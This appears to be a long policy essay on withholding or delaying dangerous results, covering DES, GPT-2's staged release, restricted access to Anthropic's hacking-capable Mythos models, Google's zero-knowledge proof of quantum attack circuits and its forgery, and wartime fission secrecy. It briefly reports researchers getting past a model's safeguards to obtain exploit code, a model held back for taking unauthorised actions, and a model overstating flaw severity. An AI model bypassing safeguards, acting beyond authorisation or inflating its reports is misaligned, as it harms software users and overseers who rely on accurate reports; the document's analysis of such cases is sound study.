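(*x* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*y* ⊕ *k*) = *x* ⊕ *y*

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the two mixed messages differ without knowing the key. The cipher then passes them through substitution tables, which scramble the bits. If a particular input difference often produces the same output difference, the attacker can compare many pairs of messages and work back to the key. IBM chose tables for DES in which any given input difference produces any given output difference at most a quarter of the time.

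IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s to resist differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. At the NSA's request, IBM kept the method secret, along with the design rule that guarded against it, because publishing the rule would have pointed other cryptographers to the attack. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method in the late 1980s and published it in 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the history in 1994 and explained that disclosure would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

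Differential cryptanalysis is one of the better cases for secrecy, because DES was already designed to resist it. But the secrecy left people who used other ciphers exposed. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, and Biham and Shamir later broke it easily with the technique. NTT's designers could have guarded against the attack if they had known about it.

The tables made DES stronger, but because they were unexplained, they also fed years of suspicion that the NSA had hidden a weakness in it, as the unexplained seeds for elliptic curves did later. Both secrets date from a time when few academics worked on codes. Far more do now, and they have AI to help them, so a similar secret would probably not last sixteen years.

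### GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it intended to delay the release long enough to see how people misused the smaller versions, which had fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It released four versions in less than nine months.

| Release | Parameters |
| --- | --- |
| February 2019 | 124 million |
| May 2019 | 355 million |
| August 2019 | 774 million |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion |

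OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Between releases, it watched online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, but no strong evidence that anyone had carried it out at scale. It also gave outside researchers early access. In a Cornell team's test, readers rated the credibility of the largest version's news articles at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest version's text.

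Two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their copy of the largest version of GPT-2 in August 2019, six months after OpenAI announced the model and more than two months before it released the original. They estimated that reproducing the model would cost about $50,000 in computing. From then on, the delay could only stop people who did not know about the copy or could not use it.

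The team behind Grover, the fake-news generator, at first gave the weights of its larger models only to researchers who asked by email, then released them to everyone several months later. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, initially criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he argued that they were dangerous and that the danger was a reason for openness.

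Critics cite OpenAI's decision as a false alarm, because the predicted flood of fake news from GPT-2 never came, while supporters regard it as a useful rehearsal with a fairly harmless model. The lack of misuse does not by itself show that the delay was unnecessary, since the delay might have prevented it. But no wave of misuse followed the students' release either, which suggests there was little to prevent. OpenAI also had trouble predicting what misuse would look like. Its early worries centred on disinformation, but it reported in 2022 that people had used its later models for such things as racist role-play and spam promoting dubious medical products.

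OpenAI's staged release did little harm compared with keeping the two cryptographic results secret. Researchers outside the chosen groups had to wait to study the largest model, and OpenAI's later warnings lost some credibility. The main benefits were practice in releasing models in stages and a detector that was ready when the largest version came out.

### Mythos and the defenders it reached

By 2026 the danger was easier to demonstrate, because Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find serious software flaws and write working attacks on them. On 7 April the company gave it only to about 50 partners, under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. Simon Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, noting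 that the model had already found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

The partners used the time well, at least for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

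Progress on open-source software was slower, because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects and gave these figures in May.

| Serious flaws in open-source software | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Of those assessed, confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Of those assessed, confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
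| Reported to maintainers, including some not assessed first | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) relays that 1,596 flaws of all severities had been reported and 97 patched. The number patched was low partly because most reports were recent. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

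The backlog had grown by September, according to Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity counted 26,153 findings, fewer than 10% of which had reached maintainers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard showed 421. At the same pace, reporting the rest would take almost four more years, though many would prove false or trivial.

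In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic predicted in June that many other developers would have comparable models within six to twelve months. The delay gave defenders time to find far more flaws than they could fix, so a longer one would have helped mainly if more people had been available to check reports and write patches.

Garrity's figures also show how errors can go uncorrected until outsiders see the data. Among the flaws in the ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, but the maintainers agreed that only 51.3% were that serious. Another 18 flaws had been patched before Anthropic reported them. Someone else may have found them, or the maintainers may have removed them during other work. Either way, Anthropic's people had spent time on flaws that no longer needed a report.

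The first partners were mostly large technology and financial companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026) describes complaints from firms that supply and run the control systems in water, energy and transport. These firms had good reason to want an early start, because hackers backed by Iran had recently disrupted such systems in the United States and operators cannot easily shut down a water plant to install a patch.

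In June, Anthropic extended access to Mythos to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was to be the first EU body with access. These additions brought the total to around 200, but Anthropic itself estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

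### The June shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave trusted partners Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would have to switch both off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. The worldwide shutdown was an effect of the order, although Ivezic describes the order itself as one to cut off every customer.

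The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to the Commerce Secretary. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called the export controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced AI models.

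The order did not specify the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could do the same. Withholding a model prevents little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, and outsiders could not check it against the government's reasons.

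The company used the shutdown to train a filter that blocked the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the disruption to users continued after the models returned.

Defenders lost access along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, feared the order would discourage American companies from building models for defensive work. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (government letter quoted in Fortune, 2026), all of them American. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions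 on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on rules for future models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that the department kept the power to reimpose the controls. Some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". Washington could cut off a German hospital that relied on the model for its defences without having to explain the decision.

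### Other restricted models

OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners in June, at the government's request. In September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks, because it was worried about the model taking unauthorised actions. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, until it had more safeguards. OpenAI needed the delay to fix the model, so giving defenders early access would not have served the same purpose.

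In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout of a model but wanted independent oversight of how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore knew that OpenAI had found a problem but could not tell whether it had waited long enough.

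Restricted access has since become routine for models with strong hacking skills. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that the public could use Fable 5.1 but only vetted partners could use Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also limited GPT-6 Cyber to vetted partners, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, supports giving defenders a head start but objects that large companies depend on open-source projects that cannot afford the same access. The maintainers of those projects receive reports of flaws but cannot use the tool themselves.

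Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that such restrictions mostly hurt defenders. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, and attackers prefer them because nobody monitors their use. He would make the strongest models widely available, with monitoring, so that defenders can use their advantages in numbers and computing power. He also pointed out in July that AI had not yet caused a crisis in computer security.

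That last point was weaker by October, when a wave of critical flaws became public. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), an advocate of open models, described this as the moment when the risks started to materialise. The short gap Saxe claims would still limit how long a restriction can be useful. If attackers will have an equivalent model in four months, a restriction can give defenders a head start of up to four months, but only those with access to the restricted model can use it.

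### Export controls on quantum technology

Governments can also restrict knowledge before anyone has built a dangerous product. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department put advanced quantum computers and related technology under export control. Ivezic explains that the rule covers "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled knowledge with a foreign national inside the United States. An engineer may need a licence to explain a machine to a foreign colleague in the same laboratory. For nationals of some countries, officials refuse licences by default.

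Because published results are exempt, the rule mainly restricts engineering knowledge that companies keep to themselves. A group can still post a new resource estimate. In 2017 two lawyers, Kimberly Strosnider and Doron Hindin, warned the National Academies that stricter controls on biology could backfire, because researchers might rely on the exemption for public information and skip security reviews before publication. The same could happen in quantum computing, where a paper is exempt once it is public but a conversation about the unpublished work may not be.

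Outsiders also cannot properly assess the limits on quantum computers. *New Scientist* reported in July 2024 that several countries had adopted nearly identical controls, starting at 34 qubits with low error rates, and that none would explain the scientific basis for that number. Most of the harm falls on foreign researchers and the laboratories that want to hire them, but it is hard to measure because there is no record of the discussions that never took place.

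### Limits on biological training data

Developers of AI models for biology can release a model publicly but withhold some data from its training. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, did this with Evo 2, whose weights were released in 2025. The model was trained on DNA from across the living world, but to make it harder to misuse, the developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

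The omission worked, in that Evo 2 was very poor at predicting the sequences of those viruses or the effects of mutations in their proteins. Researchers who wanted to use it for vaccine work or to assess new strains lost the same abilities, so much of the harm fell on the people most likely to use such a model for surveillance.

Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people out of its training data, but this was fairly easy to undo in part. In 2025 James Black and colleagues trained the model further on sequences from 110 of these viruses. It became better at predicting viruses it had not seen. It also gained some ability to recognise mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape immunity, although the extra training had included no sequences from that virus. This ability was still weak, with a score of 0.6 on a test where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the sequences are public,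 and someone with more data and computing power might do better.

Filtering has worked better for models that learn from text. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed documents about dangerous biology before training models with 6.9 billion parameters, and found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use dangerous information when given it, for example through a search tool.

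The two results differ partly because the groups tried to remove different things. Dangerous instructions are a tiny part of ordinary text, and a model can do most jobs without them. Vaccine designers and attackers both want the model to understand viral genomes, so removing those genomes hurts legitimate users much more.

### When a short delay is worth its cost

Supporters of delay can accept all these drawbacks and still argue that waiting a few weeks or months to publish is sometimes worthwhile. Their argument is strongest when someone is already working on a fix, as with most software flaws. Without a fix, waiting may only postpone the harm.

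Whether a delay works also depends on how close other groups are to the same result. If rivals would find it about once a year on average, there is a 78% chance that none will find it during a three-month delay. If they would find it four times a year, the chance falls to 37%, and the discoverer should give defenders at least a partial warning sooner. The people working on a fix also have to know about the result, and each additional person told makes a leak more likely.

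A fixed end date keeps a short delay from becoming a long one. The discoverer can always find a reason to wait another month, and the maker of the faulty product often wants the extra time. If the date is announced in advance, as with the usual 90 days, outsiders can also notice when it has passed. GCHQ set no end date for its secret, so nothing forced the agency to reconsider when academics published the same ideas.

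Project Glasswing met the first condition and, for some months, probably the second. But Anthropic tied wider release to developing better safeguards rather than to a date. It released Fable 5 after nine weeks, while the version with fewer safeguards remained restricted. In April, a water company outside the programme could not have known whether to wait for access or spend its money on another defence.

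## Proving a result without publishing the method

Delaying a paper also delays any warning it contains. In March 2026, Google's quantum researchers tried to avoid this. They published the computing resources needed for a new attack on elliptic curve cryptography, with a zero-knowledge proof that they had found it, but kept the attack itself secret. Within about two months, a security company had forged the proof and a researcher in France had worked out a similar attack.

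### Google's secret circuits

Around the middle of 2025, Craig Gidney found an improvement that cut the computing resources needed for quantum attacks on elliptic curves about tenfold. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) writes that he had published similar improvements before and meant to publish this one, but for the first time he met pushback. Some companies, especially hardware makers, might not replace their old encryption before a code-breaking quantum computer arrives, and in that case the details could help attackers more than defenders. Gidney thinks such a machine is unlikely to exist within years, but he puts the chance above 10% and considers that high enough to settle the matter for anyone who works in security.

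As a compromise, Google published the estimate and proved that the circuits existed. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026), the company's announcement, says that Google also consulted the US government but does not describe what officials advised. It urges other research teams to follow the same procedure.

In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) defend publishing their estimates of the resources an attack needs while withholding the circuits. They published the estimates because people who think an attack needs more resources than it does will wait too long to migrate. They withheld the circuits by analogy with coordinated disclosure, in which researchers often wait longer to publish a flaw that is hard to fix. They added the proof because a cryptocurrency's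 value depends partly on public confidence, so someone could attack it just by announcing a frightening estimate without support.

The estimate counts logical qubits and Toffoli gates. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1. It is slow on an error-corrected machine, so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines how long an attack takes. Earlier designs kept either the number of qubits or the number of gates low, but not both. The design with the fewest qubits needed about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates, while the fastest needed about 200 million gates and more than twice as many qubits. Google announced one circuit with at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another with at most 1,450 and 70 million.

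Babbush and colleagues calculate that a superconducting machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could run either circuit in 18 to 23 minutes. Half of the computation does not depend on the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing the key. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to intercept one.

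### How the proof works

Someone can use this kind of proof to show that they ran a public program on a secret input and got a particular output. For example, they could prove that they know two numbers that add up to 5 without revealing whether the numbers are 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. In Google's proof, the program is a simulator and the secret input is a quantum circuit.

The circuit carries out one step of the attack, adding two points on secp256k1, the elliptic curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use. The proof takes five steps.

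1. The program computes a hash of the secret circuit and makes the hash public, which ties the proof to that circuit.
2. It uses the circuit's own bytes to generate 9,024 pseudo-random test inputs.
3. It simulates the circuit on every input and stops if an answer is wrong.
4. It counts the qubits and the average number of Toffoli gates, and stops if either exceeds the limit that Google has stated.
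5. A separate piece of software, SP1, records each step of the program's run and compresses the record into a short proof that the program reached the end.

Anyone can check the short proof without seeing the circuit.

An ordinary computer can't simulate most quantum circuits of this size. Google therefore used only operations that are easy to simulate when the circuit starts from a single input. In a real attack, the same circuit would act on a combination of a huge number of inputs.

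The program derives the tests from the circuit so that Google cannot pick inputs that its circuit happens to get right. Changing a single instruction changes all the tests. A cheat could still make trivial changes over and over until a faulty circuit got a lucky set of tests, and the large number of tests is there to prevent this. If a circuit is wrong on 1% of inputs, its chance of passing is

0.99^9024 ≈ 2^(−130)

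which is hopeless however fast the cheat's computers are. A circuit that is wrong on only 0.1% of inputs would pass about once in 8,300 tries, so the proof doesn't rule out errors that small. But they hardly matter to an attacker. The whole attack uses 28 additions, so an error rate of 0.1% in each would spoil at most 2.8% of runs, and the attacker could simply run it again.

The cost of the whole attack follows from the cost of one addition. Adding points one binary digit of the secret at a time would take 512 additions. Handling 16 digits together reduces this to 32, and two known shortcuts remove four more. Each addition also needs three table lookups of 2^16 gates, so if one addition takes *A* Toffoli gates,

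total = 28 × (*A* + 3 × 2^16)

The proof certifies an *A* of at most 2.7 million for the circuit with fewer qubits. That gives a total of 81 million, which Google rounded up to 90 million.

### What outsiders still had to trust

The formula uses methods that were already public, so cryptographers had little reason to doubt that step. They had more reason to doubt the number of physical qubits, which the proof does not cover. Google calculated that number separately, assuming that a physical operation fails about once in a thousand tries, that each qubit connects to four neighbours on a flat chip, and that the machine can store idle logical qubits compactly.

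Outsiders can redo some of these calculations. Google assumes that the control system needs 10 microseconds to react and adds 50% to the time for each Toffoli gate, so 70 million gates at 15 microseconds each take about 18 minutes. Outsiders can also use the certified counts to estimate what a different machine would need. Babbush and colleagues mention that denser error-correcting codes could bring the number of physical qubits closer to 100,000. But each qubit would need seven connections, some of them to distant qubits, and nobody has demonstrated that on a superconducting chip.

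Specialists disagreed about how much the proof was worth. In *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, posted to NIST's mailing list for post-quantum cryptography, Simon (2026) asked whether anyone had independently reviewed the attack, since he usually doubted such claims when the details were missing. He also asked how much safety margin lay between the attack and Google's 2029 migration deadline, which the paper does not discuss. Marin Ivezic replied that for this type of claim, a proof was arguably stronger than ordinary peer review. Jeffrey Burdges saw no reason for secrecy, because a well-funded attacker could eventually reproduce the result by hiring people. He thought the proof was a cute way to generate buzz and gain time to finish other papers.

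Ivezic's point holds for the qubit and gate counts, as long as the program that counts them is correct. A referee who reads a circuit can miss a mistake, but can also notice that something makes no sense.

### The forged proof

On 17 April, *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, presented a proof of an even better circuit, and Google's original verification code accepted the proof. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits had found mistakes in the simulator and built a circuit to exploit them, rather than making a quantum discovery.

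The simulator did not check whether every instruction in the secret circuit had a valid type, because skipping this check saved computing time. Ryan found that certain invalid instructions made the simulator carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it.

The simulator also let an operation use the same qubit as input and output, so Ryan could reset a qubit to zero whenever he liked. Quantum gates have to be reversible, but a reset is not, because the result is zero whether the qubit held 0 or 1. Ryan's circuits could therefore skip the many extra operations that genuine circuits need to clear temporary results reversibly.

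| Certified limit for one point addition | Google, fewer qubits | Google, fewer gates | Forgery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All operations | 17 million | 17 million | 8.3 million |
| Logical qubits | 1,175 | 1,425 | 1,164 |
| Toffoli gates | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 0 |

The count of zero Toffoli gates is impossible. Without these gates, a circuit of this type can flip bits and combine them by XOR, but it cannot multiply two numbers, which is necessary for adding points on a curve. Ryan's circuit actually used about 6 million. Any specialist would have spotted the fraud from the last row, but Ryan could have certified whatever number he wanted. Someone who meant to deceive people would have chosen something like 1.9 million, and the proof would have looked just as good.

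Google repaired the program and issued new proofs. Babbush and colleagues posted the revised paper on 15 April, with a note that it fixed a bug affecting the proof's soundness. The circuits had not changed, and Trail of Bits agreed that the scientific claims were unaffected.

The cryptography behind the proof had worked as designed. It certified that the program had accepted a circuit, and the program had indeed accepted one, wrongly. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and the people who write proof software. Ryan could find the mistakes because Google had published the simulator with thorough instructions. If Google had kept the simulator secret as well, outsiders would have had no way to know how little the first proof guaranteed. (The final proof also relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum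 computer could forge it without any bug.)

### The reconstruction

The forgery also gave Ryan a good idea of where Google's secret had to be. The two coordinates of a point take up 512 qubits, which leaves 663 of the 1,175 for everything else. The most demanding part of adding points is a division, and earlier quantum versions of the usual method needed about 512 extra qubits just to keep the steps reversible. That would leave too little room for the numbers, so Google must have found a way to use fewer.

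Four months before releasing the proof, Google's researchers had already described a more compact method of multiplication in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Division in this kind of arithmetic normally uses an extended form of Euclid's algorithm, which updates two pairs of numbers together. The newer method works through the first pair alone and records the choice made at each step in a compact list, then uses the list to update the second pair. The machine never has to hold both pairs at once. Gidney writes that anyone who read the team's earlier papers could have worked out the withheld method, and that the team did not expect it to stay secret until the end of the year.

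The secrecy lasted two months. On 1 June Gidney congratulated André Schrottenloher, of the French research institute Inria, on being the first to match the circuits. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) explains the design in full and links to the code. Schrottenloher chose to follow the field's earlier practice of making results reproducible and left the argument about disclosure to others.

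| Circuit | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates, one addition | Toffoli gates, whole attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

The last column comes from the formula above. The whole attack needs 16 more qubits than a single addition. Schrottenloher's circuits use about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and about 10% fewer Toffoli gates.

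Google's proof covers only secp256k1, whose prime has a special form that reduces the computation needed, while much of the internet relies on other curves. Schrottenloher's paper also gives a version for any prime of the same length, which needs the same number of qubits and about 46% more gates. A website operator could not have learned the size of this difference from Google's proof alone.

Google's announcement also inspired a contest. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 100 people, working with AI agents, competed to reduce the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates in one point addition. Every accepted circuit went on a public leaderboard, where others could build on it. By 26 July the best entry scored 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion. One of the organisers was Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation, who also co-wrote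 Google's paper.

The comparison makes the contest's results look somewhat better than they should, because the contest's rules supply one of the two points as ordinary data instead of holding it in qubits. Long and colleagues built a version without that shortcut, and it scored about 2 billion after allowing for occasional wrong answers. That is still a third below Google's score, though the two scores are counted slightly differently.

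Some contestants also exploited the weakness in random testing. The contest, like Google, used 9,024 test inputs derived from the circuit, so these contestants made meaningless changes to their circuit until they drew a set of tests that suited it. Such redraws were the main change in 19 of 400 accepted entries. About half of the entries the organisers audited combined a redraw with a real improvement.

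Other researchers continued this work after the summer. The November paper *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites open designs for the whole attack that use 24.9 to 28.2 million Toffoli gates and 1,380 to 2,022 logical qubits. Even the highest of these gate counts is less than half of Google's lowest.

### Gidney's case against the method

After Schrottenloher's paper, Gidney gave three reasons to expect such secrets to fail, even when the researchers have not already published the main idea.

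Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Quantum computing is a small field, and Gidney thinks wide attention could easily multiply the number of people working on one of its problems by a hundred. He cites the contest as a direct result of Google's paper.

Knowing that a solution exists also helps people find it. Gidney cites the statistician George Dantzig, who solved two open problems because he thought they were homework. Someone who knows that a circuit with 1,175 qubits is possible will keep trying to improve one that needs 1,500.

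Publishing a proof reveals who knows the secret. If code-breaking quantum computers already existed, a criminal or a government could threaten those people until they talked. Gidney thinks it would be idiotic in that situation to announce that you alone knew how to run the attack with far fewer computing resources.

He enjoyed the experiment but concludes that it had negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and that researchers "should just publish openly". This contradicts the advice in Google's announcement two months earlier. A laboratory that accepts his objections but still fears helping attackers could instead announce nothing.

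### Did two months of secrecy help?

The secrecy can't have prevented an attack in April or May 2026, because nobody had a quantum computer that could run the circuits. To prevent a later attack, it would have had to last until such a machine existed and some systems were still vulnerable. An attacker who gets a machine in 2030 can use Schrottenloher's circuits, or the better ones that followed.

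Defenders did not lose much in those two months either, because they had the numbers. They lost more in the roughly ten months between Gidney's discovery and the announcement, when the public estimate of the resources the attack needed was about ten times too high. Some of that delay was normal, since Gidney says it can take him months to write up a result. He does not say how much of the delay came from the argument over publication. If the proof was the only way to end that argument, it helped defenders by getting the numbers out at all.

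But the proof may not have been necessary for that. Oratomic published its own estimate openly at the same time. Marcel Tiepelt, another subscriber to the mailing list, did not find Google's figures very surprising, since Gidney had published comparable figures for RSA in 2025, along with the details. Most cryptographers would probably have believed the team on its reputation. The proof mattered more for the cryptocurrency community, which has heard many false alarms and had an expensive decision to make.

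One failure with a badly kept secret is limited evidence about better-kept ones. IBM's differential cryptanalysis stayed hidden for about sixteen years, partly because IBM did not announce that it was hiding anything. Google's approach requires an announcement, and AI agents can now do much of the subsequent searching for what was withheld. I expect a secret with no closely related published work to last longer than two months, but not the several years that a migration takes.

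### Publishing a hash

A group that only wants to prove later that it had a result can use a much simpler method. It can publish a hash of its paper, which is a short string of characters computed from the text. When the group releases the paper, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches. Nobody knows how to find two texts with the same hash under a good modern hash function, so the group cannot swap in a different paper.

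Scientists did something similar in the seventeenth century with anagrams. In 1610 Galileo sent other astronomers a jumble of letters that concealed a Latin sentence about Saturn, which looked to him like three bodies. Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars. Robert Hooke published "ceiiinosssttuv" in 1676 and explained two years later that it stood for *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"), his law of springs. Kepler's mistake shows that the same letters can make more than one sentence, so a dishonest scientist could have published a jumble first and fitted a discovery to it later.

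A hash removes that ambiguity, but it hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. Michael DeBono showed this in November 2026 when he used AI models to guess the hashed title of Anthropic's lattice paper. If the models had narrowed the possibilities to a billion, a computer that hashes a million titles a second could have tried them all in 17 minutes. Adding 128 random binary digits to the title before hashing it would have multiplied the work by 2^128. Aaronson called the title pretty self-explanatory for cryptographers, even without the paper. He wondered why Anthropic had not released the paper once the rumours started, given that the attack posed no immediate threat.

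Google's proof contains a hash of each circuit, which is safe to publish because a circuit with millions of operations is far too long to guess. If Google ever publishes the circuits, readers can check that they are the ones it had in March 2026.

If laboratories posted a dated hash whenever they obtained a sensitive result, monitors could measure the publication lag, which they otherwise can't. On publication, outsiders would learn how long each laboratory had held its result, and could correct their estimates of how far the public record trails behind what laboratories know. Laboratories would have to number their hashes and eventually account for all of them, because otherwise a company could post a hundred and reveal only the ones that made it look prompt. The hashes would not warn anyone before publication, since a hash reveals nothing about the result, including whether it is true.

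### When a proof without the method could help monitors

A proof like Google's is useful only if a computer can check the claim exactly. A program can check the sum of two points on a curve, which has one right answer, and it can count gates. No such program exists for the claim that a modified virus spreads between mammals. In Anthropic's trial on planning a biological weapon, a proof could have confirmed the average scores but not that the plans would work.

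The checking program also has to be correct, and the best evidence of that is that capable people have tried and failed to break it. A laboratory could publish the program and offer a reward for forgeries before it has a result to announce. One outsider found serious mistakes in Google's simulator in about two weeks, so monitors should treat the first proof from a new program as provisional.

The hardest condition to meet is publishing a number that doesn't reveal too much. Defenders need a precise number to plan with, but that precision also gives rivals a target. Google could have announced "fewer than 2,000 logical qubits and 150 million gates", which would still have warned people that the attack required far fewer resources than before while revealing less about how. Defenders would have underestimated the danger, though by much less than they did before the announcement.

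Software flaws meet the first condition well. A program can confirm that a secret input makes a product do something forbidden. Earlier researchers had tested zero-knowledge proofs on flaws that were already public. Trail of Bits thinks such proofs can convince people that they need a patch, but cannot replace full disclosure after an embargo, because defenders also need the technical details. The proofs may also reveal too much now that AI agents can find a flaw from a rough description of it. A discoverer could withhold the product's name until a patch was ready, but then the product's users would not know that the warning applied to them.

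## What outsiders can learn from silence

A group may choose to announce nothing if it thinks even a proof would reveal too much. Physicists working on nuclear fission began withholding their results in 1940, and two years later a Soviet physicist correctly inferred from the gap in the journals that the research had become secret.

### Nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

The German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann published their discovery of fission in January 1939. Other laboratories quickly repeated the experiment, and a review written at the end of the year covered nearly 100 papers on fission. Whether a bomb was possible depended on how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. If there are enough, each fission triggers more than one further fission, and the reaction grows explosively.

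Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, wanted to keep the number of neutrons released per fission out of print. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest withholding it, and he later persuaded colleagues at Columbia University to delay papers they had already sent to a journal. Joliot-Curie declined, partly because the American press had already heard about related work. The Columbia papers then appeared, and on 22 April Joliot-Curie's group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission. Within days, German physicists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives. The same paper alarmed physicists in Britain at about the same time.

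Szilard's plan failed because it needed everyone's agreement. If ten laboratories had each been 90% likely to comply, the chance of all ten complying would have been 35%.

War made agreement easier. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, calculated that the critical mass of pure uranium-235 was about 600 grams. Aaronson later thought of this calculation when he heard about Google's withheld circuits. Peierls had published a general formula for critical mass in 1939, when physicists were thinking of natural uranium and expected the answer to be many tonnes. This time he and Frisch told the British government and published nothing. The true figure for a bare sphere is about 50 kilograms, but their estimate persuaded officials to take the bomb seriously.

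In the United States, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee that year to review papers on fission before publication. Under this voluntary scheme, journal editors sent submissions to the committee, which asked authors to delay publication. Journals recorded the date each paper arrived, so authors kept their claim to a discovery. Reports on plutonium that reached the *Physical Review* in 1941 appeared in 1946.

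The secrecy hid some useful details. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had found that very pure graphite would work in a reactor, but did not publish the measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe tested graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians dispute how much Bothe's result mattered, since German officials also thought that making graphite pure enough would cost too much.

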